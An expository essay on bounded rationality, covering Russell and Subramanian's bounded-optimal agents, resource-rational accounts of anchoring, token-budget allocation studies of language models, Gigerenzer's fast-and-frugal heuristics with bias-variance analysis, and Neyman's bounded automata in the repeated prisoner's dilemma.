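In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a theory of rationality that evaluates an agent's program rather than its individual acts or deliberations. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run does better, on average, in the environments it will face. The theory relies on the fact that a designer can do some of the reasoning in advance. For example, an engineer can spend months working out how long a mail-sorting machine should examine each letter, so that the machine doesn't have to calculate this while it sorts.

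### The definition

Russell and Subramanian first describe an agent by its behaviour alone. An agent function f gives an action for every possible history of observations, and one of the possible actions is to do nothing yet. Let E be a set of environments, each with a probability, and let V(f, E) be the expected utility of behaving as f prescribes. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f* = argmax V(f, E), over all functions f,

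where "argmax" means whichever f gives the highest value. But there may be no program that behaves this way. A chess program could find the best move by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but its clock would run out first. It would eventually give the right answer, perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late.

The definition of bounded optimality therefore includes the machine. Let M be the machine and L(M) the set of programs it can run. Running a program l on M produces some behaviour, delays included, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of that behaviour. A bounded-optimal program is

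l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M).

Some program always meets this standard, because the machine can run only finitely many. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

I. J. Good's type II rationality also counts the time that thinking takes, but it applies to one decision at a time. An agent meets this standard if it carries out the sequence of computations that leads to the best choice in its current situation. In chess, it would examine exactly the continuations that reveal the best move within the time limit. Selecting those continuations can be harder than choosing the move, and the standard does not count the time this selection takes. A bounded-optimal program may examine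 the wrong continuations in a particular position, provided that no other program does better over all its games. On Russell and Subramanian's reading of Good, the two standards coincide only for a program designed for a single decision in a single situation.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several recognition procedures, each with a fixed running time and a fixed probability of being right. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current one using the result of the most accurate procedure it has completed, or rejects it if it has completed none.

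If the designer knows when the next letter will arrive, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes before then. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the result's value by c, the best program is the procedure with the highest value of q − ct, where q is its accuracy and t its running time. When the arrival time is uncertain, running procedures in sequence can do better than running only one. In an invented example, the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A fast procedure takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, and a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other result 0.

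| Program | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Slow only | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.66 |

The third program has a fairly good answer after 1 second and a better one after 6 seconds. The next letter arrives between those times with probability 0.5 and after 6 seconds with probability 0.4.

With 40 procedures to choose from, the designer could build an enormous number of sequences. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one best sequence runs its procedures in order of increasing accuracy, so the designer only has to choose which ones to include. That still leaves about a trillion selections, but the designer doesn't have to test them all. For each procedure and each moment, the designer can calculate the value of the best sequence that ends with that procedure at that moment, using the values already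 calculated for shorter sequences.

Russell and Subramanian tried this in a simulation with 40 neural networks whose accuracy rose with their running time. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence earned about 7 per cent more utility per second than the single network on the same hardware. Its performance also hardly changed when the gaps between letters became more irregular. The size of the gain depends on the accuracy curve they assumed, but the sequence gains because it has a rough answer ready, which helps any machine that may be interrupted at any time.

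A designer may have to learn the procedures from examples. Suppose each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of its accuracy is within δ of the truth. The resulting program then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most ε + 2δ. This bound still assumes that the designer knows the running times and how the arrival times vary.

### Allowing for a faster machine

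A slightly faster processor can change which program is best, so results about strict bounded optimality rarely carry over from one machine to another. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they usually deal with it by ignoring constant factors. Russell and Subramanian do the same. A program l is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there are constants k and n₀ such that

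V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E) for every program l′ and every n above n₀.

Here n is an environment's complexity, V* is the program's worst result among the environments in E of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times as fast. So in all sufficiently complex environments, l would do at least as well as any rival if its machine were k times as fast as the rival's.

This weaker standard allows one program to work under many kinds of time pressure. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and joins them into one program that runs them in that order. When interrupted, it returns the best answer it has completed. Suppose a rival program is interrupted after t seconds. The program for the next deadline on the list, which is less than 2t, gives an answer at least as good as the rival's. Running that program and all the earlier ones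 takes less than twice that deadline, and so less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the joined program therefore has an answer at least as good as the rival's by time t.

In Russell and Subramanian's illustration, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The joined program runs the first procedure twice and then the third. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds, the best program on the original machine scores 0.25. On a machine four times as fast, the joined program scores 0.55 and the best program for these deadlines would score 0.58. Most of the improvement comes from the extra speed, but a designer who doesn't know the deadlines loses only 0.03.

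When the machine is penalized for time and nothing interrupts it, the joined program also needs a rule for stopping. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that penalty would have reached. The machine then satisfices, as Simon's house seller does, but its designer has calculated the level.

A factor of four is acceptable for many purposes, but the definition allows any constant k. A chess program that needed a machine a million times as fast to match its rivals could still qualify. Russell and Subramanian accept that the standard would mean little if k were enormous.

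### What the designer has to know

A bounded-optimal machine runs its program without choosing how to think, so it avoids the regress of thinking about how to think. It may spend too long on an easy letter or send a letter to the wrong bin, but these mistakes aren't faults in the program if every alternative would do worse overall. Under this theory, a rational choice no longer has to be the best one.

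The designer has to do the difficult calculation, which requires knowing the machine, the utility function and the probability of each environment, and then searching the programs. Designers have limited time too, and could ask how long they should search. This matters little for the mail sorter, because months of design work add almost nothing to the cost of sorting each letter if the machine sorts millions of them. A person who faces one unfamiliar decision has no designer, and any effort spent working out how to decide serves only that decision.

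The definition also sets no limit on the designer's own reasoning. Suppose E contains only the bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi. The bounded-optimal program immediately takes the better option, but only someone who knows the digit can tell which program that is. The same is true of Halpern and colleagues' question about whether a number is prime. For a single question, bounded optimality therefore requires as much of the designer as logical omniscience requires of the machine. The standard is more useful when E contains far more questions than a program could store answers to, because a good program then has to calculate or guess.

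Russell and Subramanian avoid the problem by using a short list of procedures with known properties. They think strict bounded optimality will probably be hard to achieve with a larger range of programs, and they expect that finding good ones will depend heavily on learning.

### Minds as limited machines

*Resource-rational analysis*, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies a similar idea to people. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes it as a form of rational analysis, which explains a mental process by the goal it serves. The researcher includes a penalty for mental effort in the person's utility function, works out the best way to think given that penalty, and compares the result with what people do. Evolution and experience would have to produce this way of thinking in people,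 as an engineer produces the mail sorter's program.

Its best-known application is to anchoring. People who consider a number before estimating a quantity tend to give an estimate too close to that number, the anchor. According to one prominent explanation, they start from the anchor, adjust their estimate in the right direction and stop too soon. *Pause before action* explains that Lieder and colleagues model the adjustment as a series of small proposed changes, which the person accepts or rejects partly by chance. She is more likely to accept a change if the new value seems more probable to her than the current one. With enough changes, the anchor would no longer affect her estimate, but each change takes time.

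Suppose, with invented numbers, that an anchor makes someone's first estimate of a building's height 100 metres too high. Each adjustment removes a tenth of the remaining error on average, and takes enough effort that it is worth making only if it removes at least 1 metre. The first adjustment removes 10 metres, but the 23rd would remove slightly less than 1, so she should stop after 22, when her estimate is still about 10 metres too high. If each adjustment took three times the effort, it would have to remove at least 3 metres, so she should stop after 12, when her estimate is about 28 metres too high. On this account, a biased estimate can result from the best use of limited effort.

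Critics charge that a researcher can fit any behaviour by choosing the penalty for thinking afterwards. In the example, if people stopped 50 metres too high, a penalty of about 5 metres per adjustment would make that optimal too. The researcher also decides which mental operations people have. An engineer can list and time a mail sorter's procedures, but nobody has such a list for the mind. Finding some penalty that makes a bias optimal is therefore not evidence that the bias is optimal.

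A better test of the theory is to make adjusting harder, which should make anchoring stronger. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes earlier experiments in which participants with depleted mental resources adjusted less from the anchor, as predicted. But its own study found that sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel when woken at night, did not magnify anchoring. A defender of the theory could say that grogginess doesn't make this kind of adjustment harder, but without a separate measure of effort, that reply is an example of what the critics complain about. The results for depleted participants are not decisive either, because tired people might stop adjusting early without stopping at the best point.

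Another test is to estimate the limit in one task and use it to predict behaviour in a different one. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model that updates a belief by drawing samples until it meets a stopping rule. When it stops after few samples, its errors depend on the task. If it starts from its own previous belief, it tends to repeat its last prediction, and if it starts from a number supplied by someone else, it stays too close to that number. A researcher could therefore use a person's repeated predictions to estimate how soon she stops sampling, and then predict how strongly a supplied number will affect her. This leaves much less freedom to adjust the assumed limit afterwards.

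Success in such a test would show that one limit underlies several biases, but not that people stop thinking at the best moment. To show that they do, a researcher would have to measure the time and effort of thinking separately from the behaviour these are meant to explain. Bronchetti and colleagues came close to doing this for attention, and found that people misjudged how much time and effort it took.

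### Reasoning budgets in language models

Language models are easier to study in one respect, because many write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can count the tokens (words or parts of words) in this reasoning and limit how many the model may use.

Longer reasoning usually brings diminishing returns. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) reports tests of three small open models at set reasoning lengths. On school mathematics problems, Tülu-3-8B was wrong 86 per cent of the time with no reasoning, 15 per cent with 256 tokens and 12 per cent with 2,048. With 2,048 tokens for a set of such problems, it would average 0.88 correct answers if it used them all on one problem, and 6.8 if it used 256 on each of eight. On much harder competition problems, extra length helped all three models very little. A model with a limited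 budget therefore has to recognise when to move on to another problem.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models adapt their reasoning to the task when nothing limits its length. Each of their 3,000 puzzles had 3 to 16 switches, two of which determined whether a light was on. The model knew the rule, such as "both switches are on", and had to use a list of trials to find the pair. It could check one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit. Hu and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 and V3 and two versions of Qwen3, and had another model classify their strategies. That model agreed with human judgements in 86 of 100 cases.

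With very few switches, the models mostly checked pairs one at a time. As the number of possible pairs grew, they more often worked by eliminating pairs, which keeps more possibilities under consideration at once but can shorten the search. DeepSeek R1 also wrote more when there were more switches or trials. It stayed almost perfectly accurate under every rule, while V3, which lacked R1's training in reasoning, became less accurate on the rule "exactly one switch is on" as the number of switches grew. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to use their resources rationally without a reward for saving effort.

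That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The models were not penalized for using extra tokens, so the experiment could not show whether they would stop when more reasoning was no longer worth the extra tokens. Answers to larger puzzles may be longer simply because there are more pairs to check. Hu and colleagues themselves mention that the answers could be long because the models struggle to keep track of intermediate results.

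Hu and colleagues' explanation of one finding also resembles the practice that critics of resource-rational analysis object to. The models eliminated pairs less often under the rule "exactly one switch is on", and the Qwen models hardly did so. Hu and colleagues suggest that trials under this rule eliminate too few pairs to justify the effort. Suppose there are 16 switches, which make 120 pairs, and eight switches are on in a trial.

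| Rule | Pairs left if the light is on | Pairs left if it is off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches are on | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| Exactly one switch is on | 64 | 56 | 60 |

If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, the average trial eliminates more pairs under the second rule than under the first. The explanation could still be right for a model that starts with the trials where the light is on, since these eliminate the most pairs under the first rule. But nobody measured the resources a model needs to keep track of the remaining pairs, so the claim that its choice was optimal is untested.

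*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models contests of six problems with a single budget for all six. It used 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order. The budget limited tokens when the model had no tools, and computing steps when it could run programs. Each model got either 20 or 80 per cent of what it normally used without a limit.

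Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. From the results they calculated the expected number of correct answers if the model had divided the contest budget in the best way. They call this calculation the oracle. The table gives each model's actual score out of six, followed by the oracle's, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | No tools, 20% | No tools, 80% | Tools, 20% | Tools, 80% |
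|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 4.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 5.1 |
| Hy-3 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 3.2 | 1.2 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 4.6 / 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 5.1 |

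The oracle scored higher in 71 of the 72 comparisons (six models, three subjects, two settings and two budgets) and tied in the other. Reading six problems at once explains little of the gap. When Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked for only one answer, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

The gap overstates what a model could gain by allocating its budget better. The oracle uses results for the problems in the contest, which the model can't know beforehand. It also selects the budget levels that happened to work well. If a model solved a problem half the time at every level, the best of its five observed success rates would average about 75 per cent. Three of the oracle's scores without tools are also puzzling. They are slightly above 4, but as Wang and colleagues describe the budget levels, 20 per cent covers at most four problems.

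They also compared the models' scores with an equal division of the budget. With no tools and the 80 per cent budget, an equal division did better than the model's own division for three of the six models according to their summary, and for four according to their detailed results. But this was a generous test, because they counted a problem as solved under equal division if even one of 25 runs at that problem had found the answer within an equal share of the budget.

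The order of the problems gives clearer evidence of poor allocation, because the models seem to have used their tokens on whatever came first. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was unrelated to difficulty. At the 20 per cent budget, the first problem took between 21 and 53 per cent of the output, compared with an equal share of 17 per cent.

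With tools, a model can see how an attempt is going and change its plan. Annotators examined the problems that the oracle would have spent budget on and the model missed. At the 20 per cent budget, four of the six models missed these problems most often because they had spent the budget on others. At 80 per cent, four of the six missed them most often because they had stopped after making partial progress. In 38 to 63 per cent of their runs, four models changed strategy in response to what they saw, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. Yet GPT-5.5 came fairly close to the oracle at the larger budget, so a model can sometimes allocate its budget well without visibly changing its plan.

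Russell and Subramanian's standard compares a program with others that the same machine could run, not with an oracle. Wang and colleagues made a few such comparisons by requiring three models, with tools and the 20 per cent budget, to try every problem once before taking a second computing step on any. In programming, this raised DeepSeek's score from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. A simple rule that required no knowledge of the answers therefore closed much of the gap in programming. In mathematics and the abstract puzzles, the rule helped in some cases and did harm in others, and Hy-3's score on the puzzles fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that a first attempt is more informative in programming because the model can compile and test its code. A brief attempt at a puzzle may use part of the budget without showing whether more effort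 would help.

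## When using less information gives better results

Some language models scored higher when a simple rule made them try every problem once, but only because their budgets were limited. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a stronger claim for heuristics, which are simple rules of judgement or choice that ignore part of the available information. The usual case for heuristics is that they save enough effort to justify some loss of accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that heuristics can be *more* accurate than methods that use all the information, even when gathering information and computing with it take no effort. They claim that there is typically a point beyond which more information or calculation makes judgements worse.

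### Take-the-best

The main example in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The rule relies on cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is how often the city with the feature is larger, among pairs where only one city has it. For German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the football cue has a validity of 0.87.

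Someone who uses take-the-best follows these steps:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses that one. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she recalls what she knows about the most valid cue.
3. If she knows that one city has the feature, and does not know that the other has it, she stops and chooses the first.
4. Otherwise she goes on to the next most valid cue. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

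Suppose she compares Cologne and Essen.

| Cue | Validity | Cologne | Essen |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | Yes | No |

She stops at the third cue and correctly chooses Cologne, without considering the other six, such as whether the city has a university. Someone who counted all nine would have had to guess, because both cities have five of the features. But take-the-best can also go wrong. Nuremberg has the same nine cue values as Cologne, so she would choose it over Essen too, although Essen had about 133,000 more inhabitants.

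Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the take-the-best rule on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew different shares of the cue values. On average, take-the-best was right 65.8 per cent of the time, and multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue, was right 65.7 per cent of the time. Regression always used all 20 cue values for a pair, counting recognition as a cue, while take-the-best used 5.9 on average. Even a version of take-the-best that tried the cues in random order was right 64.7 per cent of the time.

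The simpler method tied with regression while using much less information. The result doesn't show how well either method predicts anything new, because the regression weights and the validities were both calculated from the populations of the same 83 cities used in the test.

Some of the simulated people also did better when they knew less. Suppose someone has to pick the larger of two German cities and knows only which ones she has heard of. Suppose also that a city she has heard of is larger than one she hasn't 80 per cent of the time, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein found for students in Chicago. If she recognises half the cities, about half the pairs contain exactly one familiar name. She picks the familiar city in those pairs and guesses in the rest, so she is right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65 per cent of the time. If she has heard of every city, she has to guess every time and is right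 only 50 per cent of the time. In experiments, American students did slightly better on German cities than on American ones.

This effect depends on her forgetting which city names she has just learned. Not having heard of a city is evidence that it is small, and she loses this evidence if she learns the remaining names and cannot tell them from the ones she already knew. If she remembered which names were new, she could keep choosing the cities she already knew and would still be right 65 per cent of the time.

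### Known data and new data

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. They trained each method on half of each data set and tested it on the other half. They also included tallying, which counts the features each object has and picks the object with more.

| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
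|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the data it had learned from but worst on the remaining data. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences how close take-the-best would come to regression. Experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points behind, and nobody guessed that it would be ahead.

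Regression did particularly badly on dropout rates at Chicago high schools. According to Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, it was right 72 per cent of the time on the schools it had learned from but only 54 per cent on the others, while take-the-best fell from 65 to 60 per cent. Regression had to estimate 18 weights, one for each cue, from about 28 of the 57 schools. With so many weights to adjust, it could match accidental features of those schools that did not recur in the others, which statisticians call overfitting.

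### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain overfitting by dividing a method's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the true value and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. If the outcome is f + e, where f is the true value and e is the noise, and the prediction is g, with average m, then the error is (f − m) + (m − g) + e. The first term is the bias, which is fixed. The other two are independent and average zero, so the cross terms average to zero when the error is squared. The average squared error is therefore the squared bias plus the variance plus the average squared noise.

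Suppose an official has to predict next year's dropout rate at a school. The district average is 20 per cent, and this school's long-run rate is 22 per cent. The school's yearly rates have a variance of 36 around that long-run rate, so they typically differ from it by about 6 points. The official could predict the school's average over past years, which has no bias but a variance of 36 divided by the number of years. Or she could always predict 20, which has a squared bias of 4 and no variance.

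| Years of data | Error using the school's average | Error always predicting 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 9 + 36 = 45 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 |
| 9 | 0 + 4 + 36 = 40 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 |
| 36 | 0 + 1 + 36 = 37 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 |

With four years of data, she gets better results by ignoring the school's record, even though it is free and accurate. She should use it if she has more than nine years of data.

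Take-the-best is biased because it ignores every cue after the first one that separates the two objects. But it estimates only the order of the cues and the direction in which each one points, so its predictions vary less from sample to sample than those of regression. The division of error into bias, variance and noise holds exactly only for squared error. It explains the results only roughly, because a comparison of two schools is either right or wrong, and large errors in both estimates don't matter if they leave the schools in the right order.

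Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) accuse researchers of a "bias bias", a habit of reducing bias while neglecting variance. Their example of the alternative is a rule some firms use, which assumes that customers have left for good if they have bought nothing for nine months. The rule probably has a high bias, but the firm has only one number to estimate.

### Matching the rule to the environment

Gigerenzer and Todd call a heuristic *ecologically rational* to the degree that it suits the structure of the environment. A baseball fielder can catch a ball that is already high in the air by watching it and adjusting his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. He reaches the spot where the ball will land without calculating its path. The rule depends on the ball being high, and he can see whether it is.

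It is harder to tell when take-the-best will work. Gigerenzer's 1997 article *Bounded Rationality: Models of Fast and Frugal Inference* reports a proof that no method that adds up weighted cues can beat take-the-best when the best weight of each cue is greater than the weights of all later cues together, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. If only one object has the first cue, it leads by 8, and the remaining cues can reduce this lead by at most 7. Adding up all the cues therefore always gives the same answer as the first cue on which the objects differ. Three of the eight data sets that Gigerenzer's group had examined by then had weights like this.

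According to the same article, weighted methods do better when there are many cues relative to the number of objects. Regression clearly led in two of the eight data sets, by 6 and 9 percentage points, and both had many cues. One used 15 cues to compare death rates in 20 districts of Los Angeles. But these comparisons assumed complete knowledge of the data. The Chicago school data also had many cues, and take-the-best did better there on new schools. The best rule therefore depends on both the environment and how much the agent has to learn from a sample.

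An agent who doesn't know the right weights can't check whether they decrease in the required way. Todd and Gigerenzer think that evolution and learning have given people an "adaptive toolbox" of specialised rules. This could explain how a person acquires a good rule for a familiar task, but it doesn't help her choose a rule for a new one. She could try several rules on past cases, but if she has only a few cases, the rule that does best may do so by luck, which is the problem of overfitting again.

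A decision maker can sometimes use little information because someone else has already worked out which information matters. Gigerenzer and Todd describe a procedure that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues developed for classifying heart attack patients. If a patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the doctor classifies him as high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is classified as low risk. For older patients, the doctor also checks for sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. This procedure classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that could use up to 19 measurements. The doctor needs at most three facts about a patient, but the statisticians needed many patients' records to find the right questions and cut-offs.

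### Heuristics as extreme priors

The official can also combine the school's record with the district average, giving the record a weight of w and the district average a weight of 1 − w. With four years of data, her squared bias is then 4(1 − w)² and her variance is 9w². Their sum is lowest, at about 2.8, when w = 4/13, or about 0.31. Her total error is then 38.8, lower than with either method alone.

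A Bayesian would arrive at the same mixture. Suppose that before the official sees the school's record, her credences about its long-run rate are centred on 20 with a variance of 4, because schools in the district typically differ from the average by about 2 points. If these credences and the yearly variation both follow bell curves, the standard updating rule gives the record a weight of 4/(4 + 36/n) after n years. As her starting variance shrinks towards zero, so does this weight, and her prediction approaches 20. As the variance grows without limit, she comes to rely on the record alone. Both simple methods are therefore Bayesian inference with extreme priors (starting credences).

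In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) prove that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference. For tallying, the agent knows the direction of each cue and thinks that its weight is probably close to zero. The more certain she is of this, the less the data affect her estimates. In the limit, she gives every cue the same tiny weight. Only the ratios of the weights matter when she compares two objects, so counting the features in favor of each gives the same answer. For take-the-best, an increasingly strong prior makes her ignore the correlations between cues. With weak priors, both models approach ordinary regression.

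In all of Parpart and colleagues' simulations, the most accurate predictions came from priors between the two extremes. They conclude that giving some information less weight is better than ignoring it, and that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of many environments. This is the strongest reply to Gigerenzer. They accept his evidence that simple rules can beat regression but deny that the rules are accurate because they throw information away. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues also defend classical norms of rationality against Gigerenzer.

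Gigerenzer's better reply is that the agent also needs to know how strong her prior should be. He could also say that nobody carries out these Bayesian calculations in her head. That is true, but it justifies heuristics by the effort they save, and he set out to show that they have a further advantage. To see how the prior matters, suppose the official wrongly believes that schools typically differ from the average by 6 points, so her starting variance is 36. With four years of data, she gives the record a weight of 0.8. Her error is 0.16 + 5.76 + 36, or about 41.9, and she would have done better to predict 20 every time. Heuristics can therefore beat a Bayesian with a bad prior, though a Bayesian whose prior matches the environment will do at least as well as any heuristic on average.

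### Why free evidence still has value

Gigerenzer and Brighton list I. J. Good among those who hold that more information is always better, but they have not refuted his theorem that an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. The official's case shows why, since with the correct starting variance of 4, she expects her error to fall with every year of data she uses.

| Years of data | Weight on the school's record | Expected error |
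|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 38.8 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 38.0 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 36.8 |

The official whose starting variance is 36 expects an even larger improvement, from an error of 72 (36 + 36) without any data to 43.2 with four years of data. Her actual error averages 40 without the data and 41.9 with it, so the free evidence makes her predictions worse. Good's theorem still holds for her, since by her own credences she was right to expect the evidence to help.

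Regression overfits for a similar reason. Someone who applies it to 28 schools and accepts the resulting weights behaves as if she had begun with no idea how large they might be. If she did have some idea, she has left it out, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent who leaves out what she already believes. The rule "always predict 20" also depends on data, because someone had to study the rest of the district to get the number 20. The results of Czerlinski and colleagues are evidence against a different principle, that a statistical method must predict better if it uses all the data in a sample than if it ignores some of it.

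### When other people respond to the limit

A limit can also help an agent by changing how other people act. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that someone who cannot receive a threat has an advantage if the person who would make it knows this and so has no reason to try. Limits on computation can have a similar effect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Their choices in the tenth round can't affect any later round, so perfectly rational players defect. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change this, they defect then too, and so on back to the first round. Each ends up with 10 points, although each could have had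 30 if both had always cooperated.

Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that limited players can do better. Each player selects a finite automaton to play the whole game. Suppose the automata can have at most nine internal states. If both players select a two-state automaton that cooperates until the other side defects and then defects for the rest of the game, they cooperate throughout and get 30 each.

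A player could improve on this only by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round, for a total of 9 × 3 + 4 = 31. But while the other side cooperates, an automaton receives the same signal every round, so it can distinguish the tenth round from the earlier ones only by being in a different state each time, which takes ten states. An automaton with nine states must first defect by the ninth round if it defects at all, and waiting until then would bring 8 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 29. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable, although defection by both players in every round would also be stable.

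If only one player had a tenth state, that player could take 31 and leave the other with 27. This cooperation therefore depends on both players being unable to count to ten. Neyman also proved that in long enough games, players can cooperate almost all the time even if their automata have many more states than there are rounds. They use more complicated strategies, which leave too few states free for counting.

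## What an unattainable ideal is good for

Nobody reasons like the ideal Bayesian agent, and simple heuristics sometimes beat methods that try to weigh everything. Economists, psychologists and philosophers still use the ideal to predict what people will do, to measure how far their reasoning falls short of it, and to give them something to aim for. It can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

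### Predicting behaviour

The economist Milton Friedman defended the ideal as a tool for prediction in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that one can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that the player judges every angle exactly and calculates the path of each ball. The player does not do this, but he would not be an expert if his shots were far from the calculated ones. Friedman thought the same reasoning applied to firms. Managers may set prices by habit, but firms that stray far from the most profitable course tend to lose money and close, so the survivors behave *as if* they had calculated it. On this view, economists should judge a theory by its predictions, even if its assumptions are false.

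Simon replied in 1963 by separating three claims: that managers want the highest profit, that they can and do work out how to get it, and that prices and output therefore settle at the most profitable levels. Friedman used the third claim to excuse the first two. Simon objected that nobody had observed firms at their most profitable levels, whereas economists can observe how managers decide. He would accept a false assumption only if it was nearly true and a small error in it led to only a small error in the conclusions.

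Neyman's automata show that a small error can matter a great deal. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, perfectly rational players always defect, but players whose automata have one state too few to count to ten can cooperate in every round.

"As if" predictions are most reliable when people repeat a choice often and soon see the results, as a billiards player does. After years of buying tickets, most commuters may have found the cheapest kind. If the price of a day ticket then falls from 7 euros to 4, making it the best buy, the theory predicts that commuters will switch at once. But a satisficer who is content to spend 120 euros on a pass may not notice for months.

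In 1997 the game theorist Robert Aumann gave five arguments for bounded rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy paraphrases along these lines:

1. Even in very simple problems, most people do not deliberately look through their options and pick the best.
2. People who want to pick the best option usually find the calculation too hard.
3. In experiments, people violate the basic assumptions of rational decision theory.
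4. In experiments, people's behaviour does not match the theory's conclusions.
5. Some of the theory's conclusions seem unreasonable as norms.

Friedman could accept arguments 1 and 2, since he cared about what people choose, not how. The experiments in 3 and 4 are evidence against his view where they resemble the choices he wanted to predict. But evidence that people depart from the ideal does not show that they are right to do so, and according to the encyclopedia, arguments 1 to 4 leave the ideal intact as a norm. Only argument 5 challenges the norm directly, and defecting in all ten rounds is arguably an example of the unreasonable conclusions it describes. Even researchers who make this argument typically change the mathematics but remain committed to optimisation and consistency. If people are not bound by a standard that nobody can meet, the difficulty of the calculation also counts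 against the norm.

### "Ought" implies "can"

Many philosophers accept that a person has no obligation to do what she cannot do. Applied to reasoning, the principle gives a short argument against the ideal:

1. If someone ought to reason in a certain way, she can reason in that way.
2. No human being can be certain of every logical truth.
3. Therefore, it is not the case that human beings ought to be certain of every logical truth.

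One reply accepts the conclusion but says the ideal is still relevant, because we can judge decisions against a standard without requiring anyone to meet it. An examiner can set an exam that no candidate could finish in the time allowed and still use the marks to see who did better, even though nobody had a duty to score 100.

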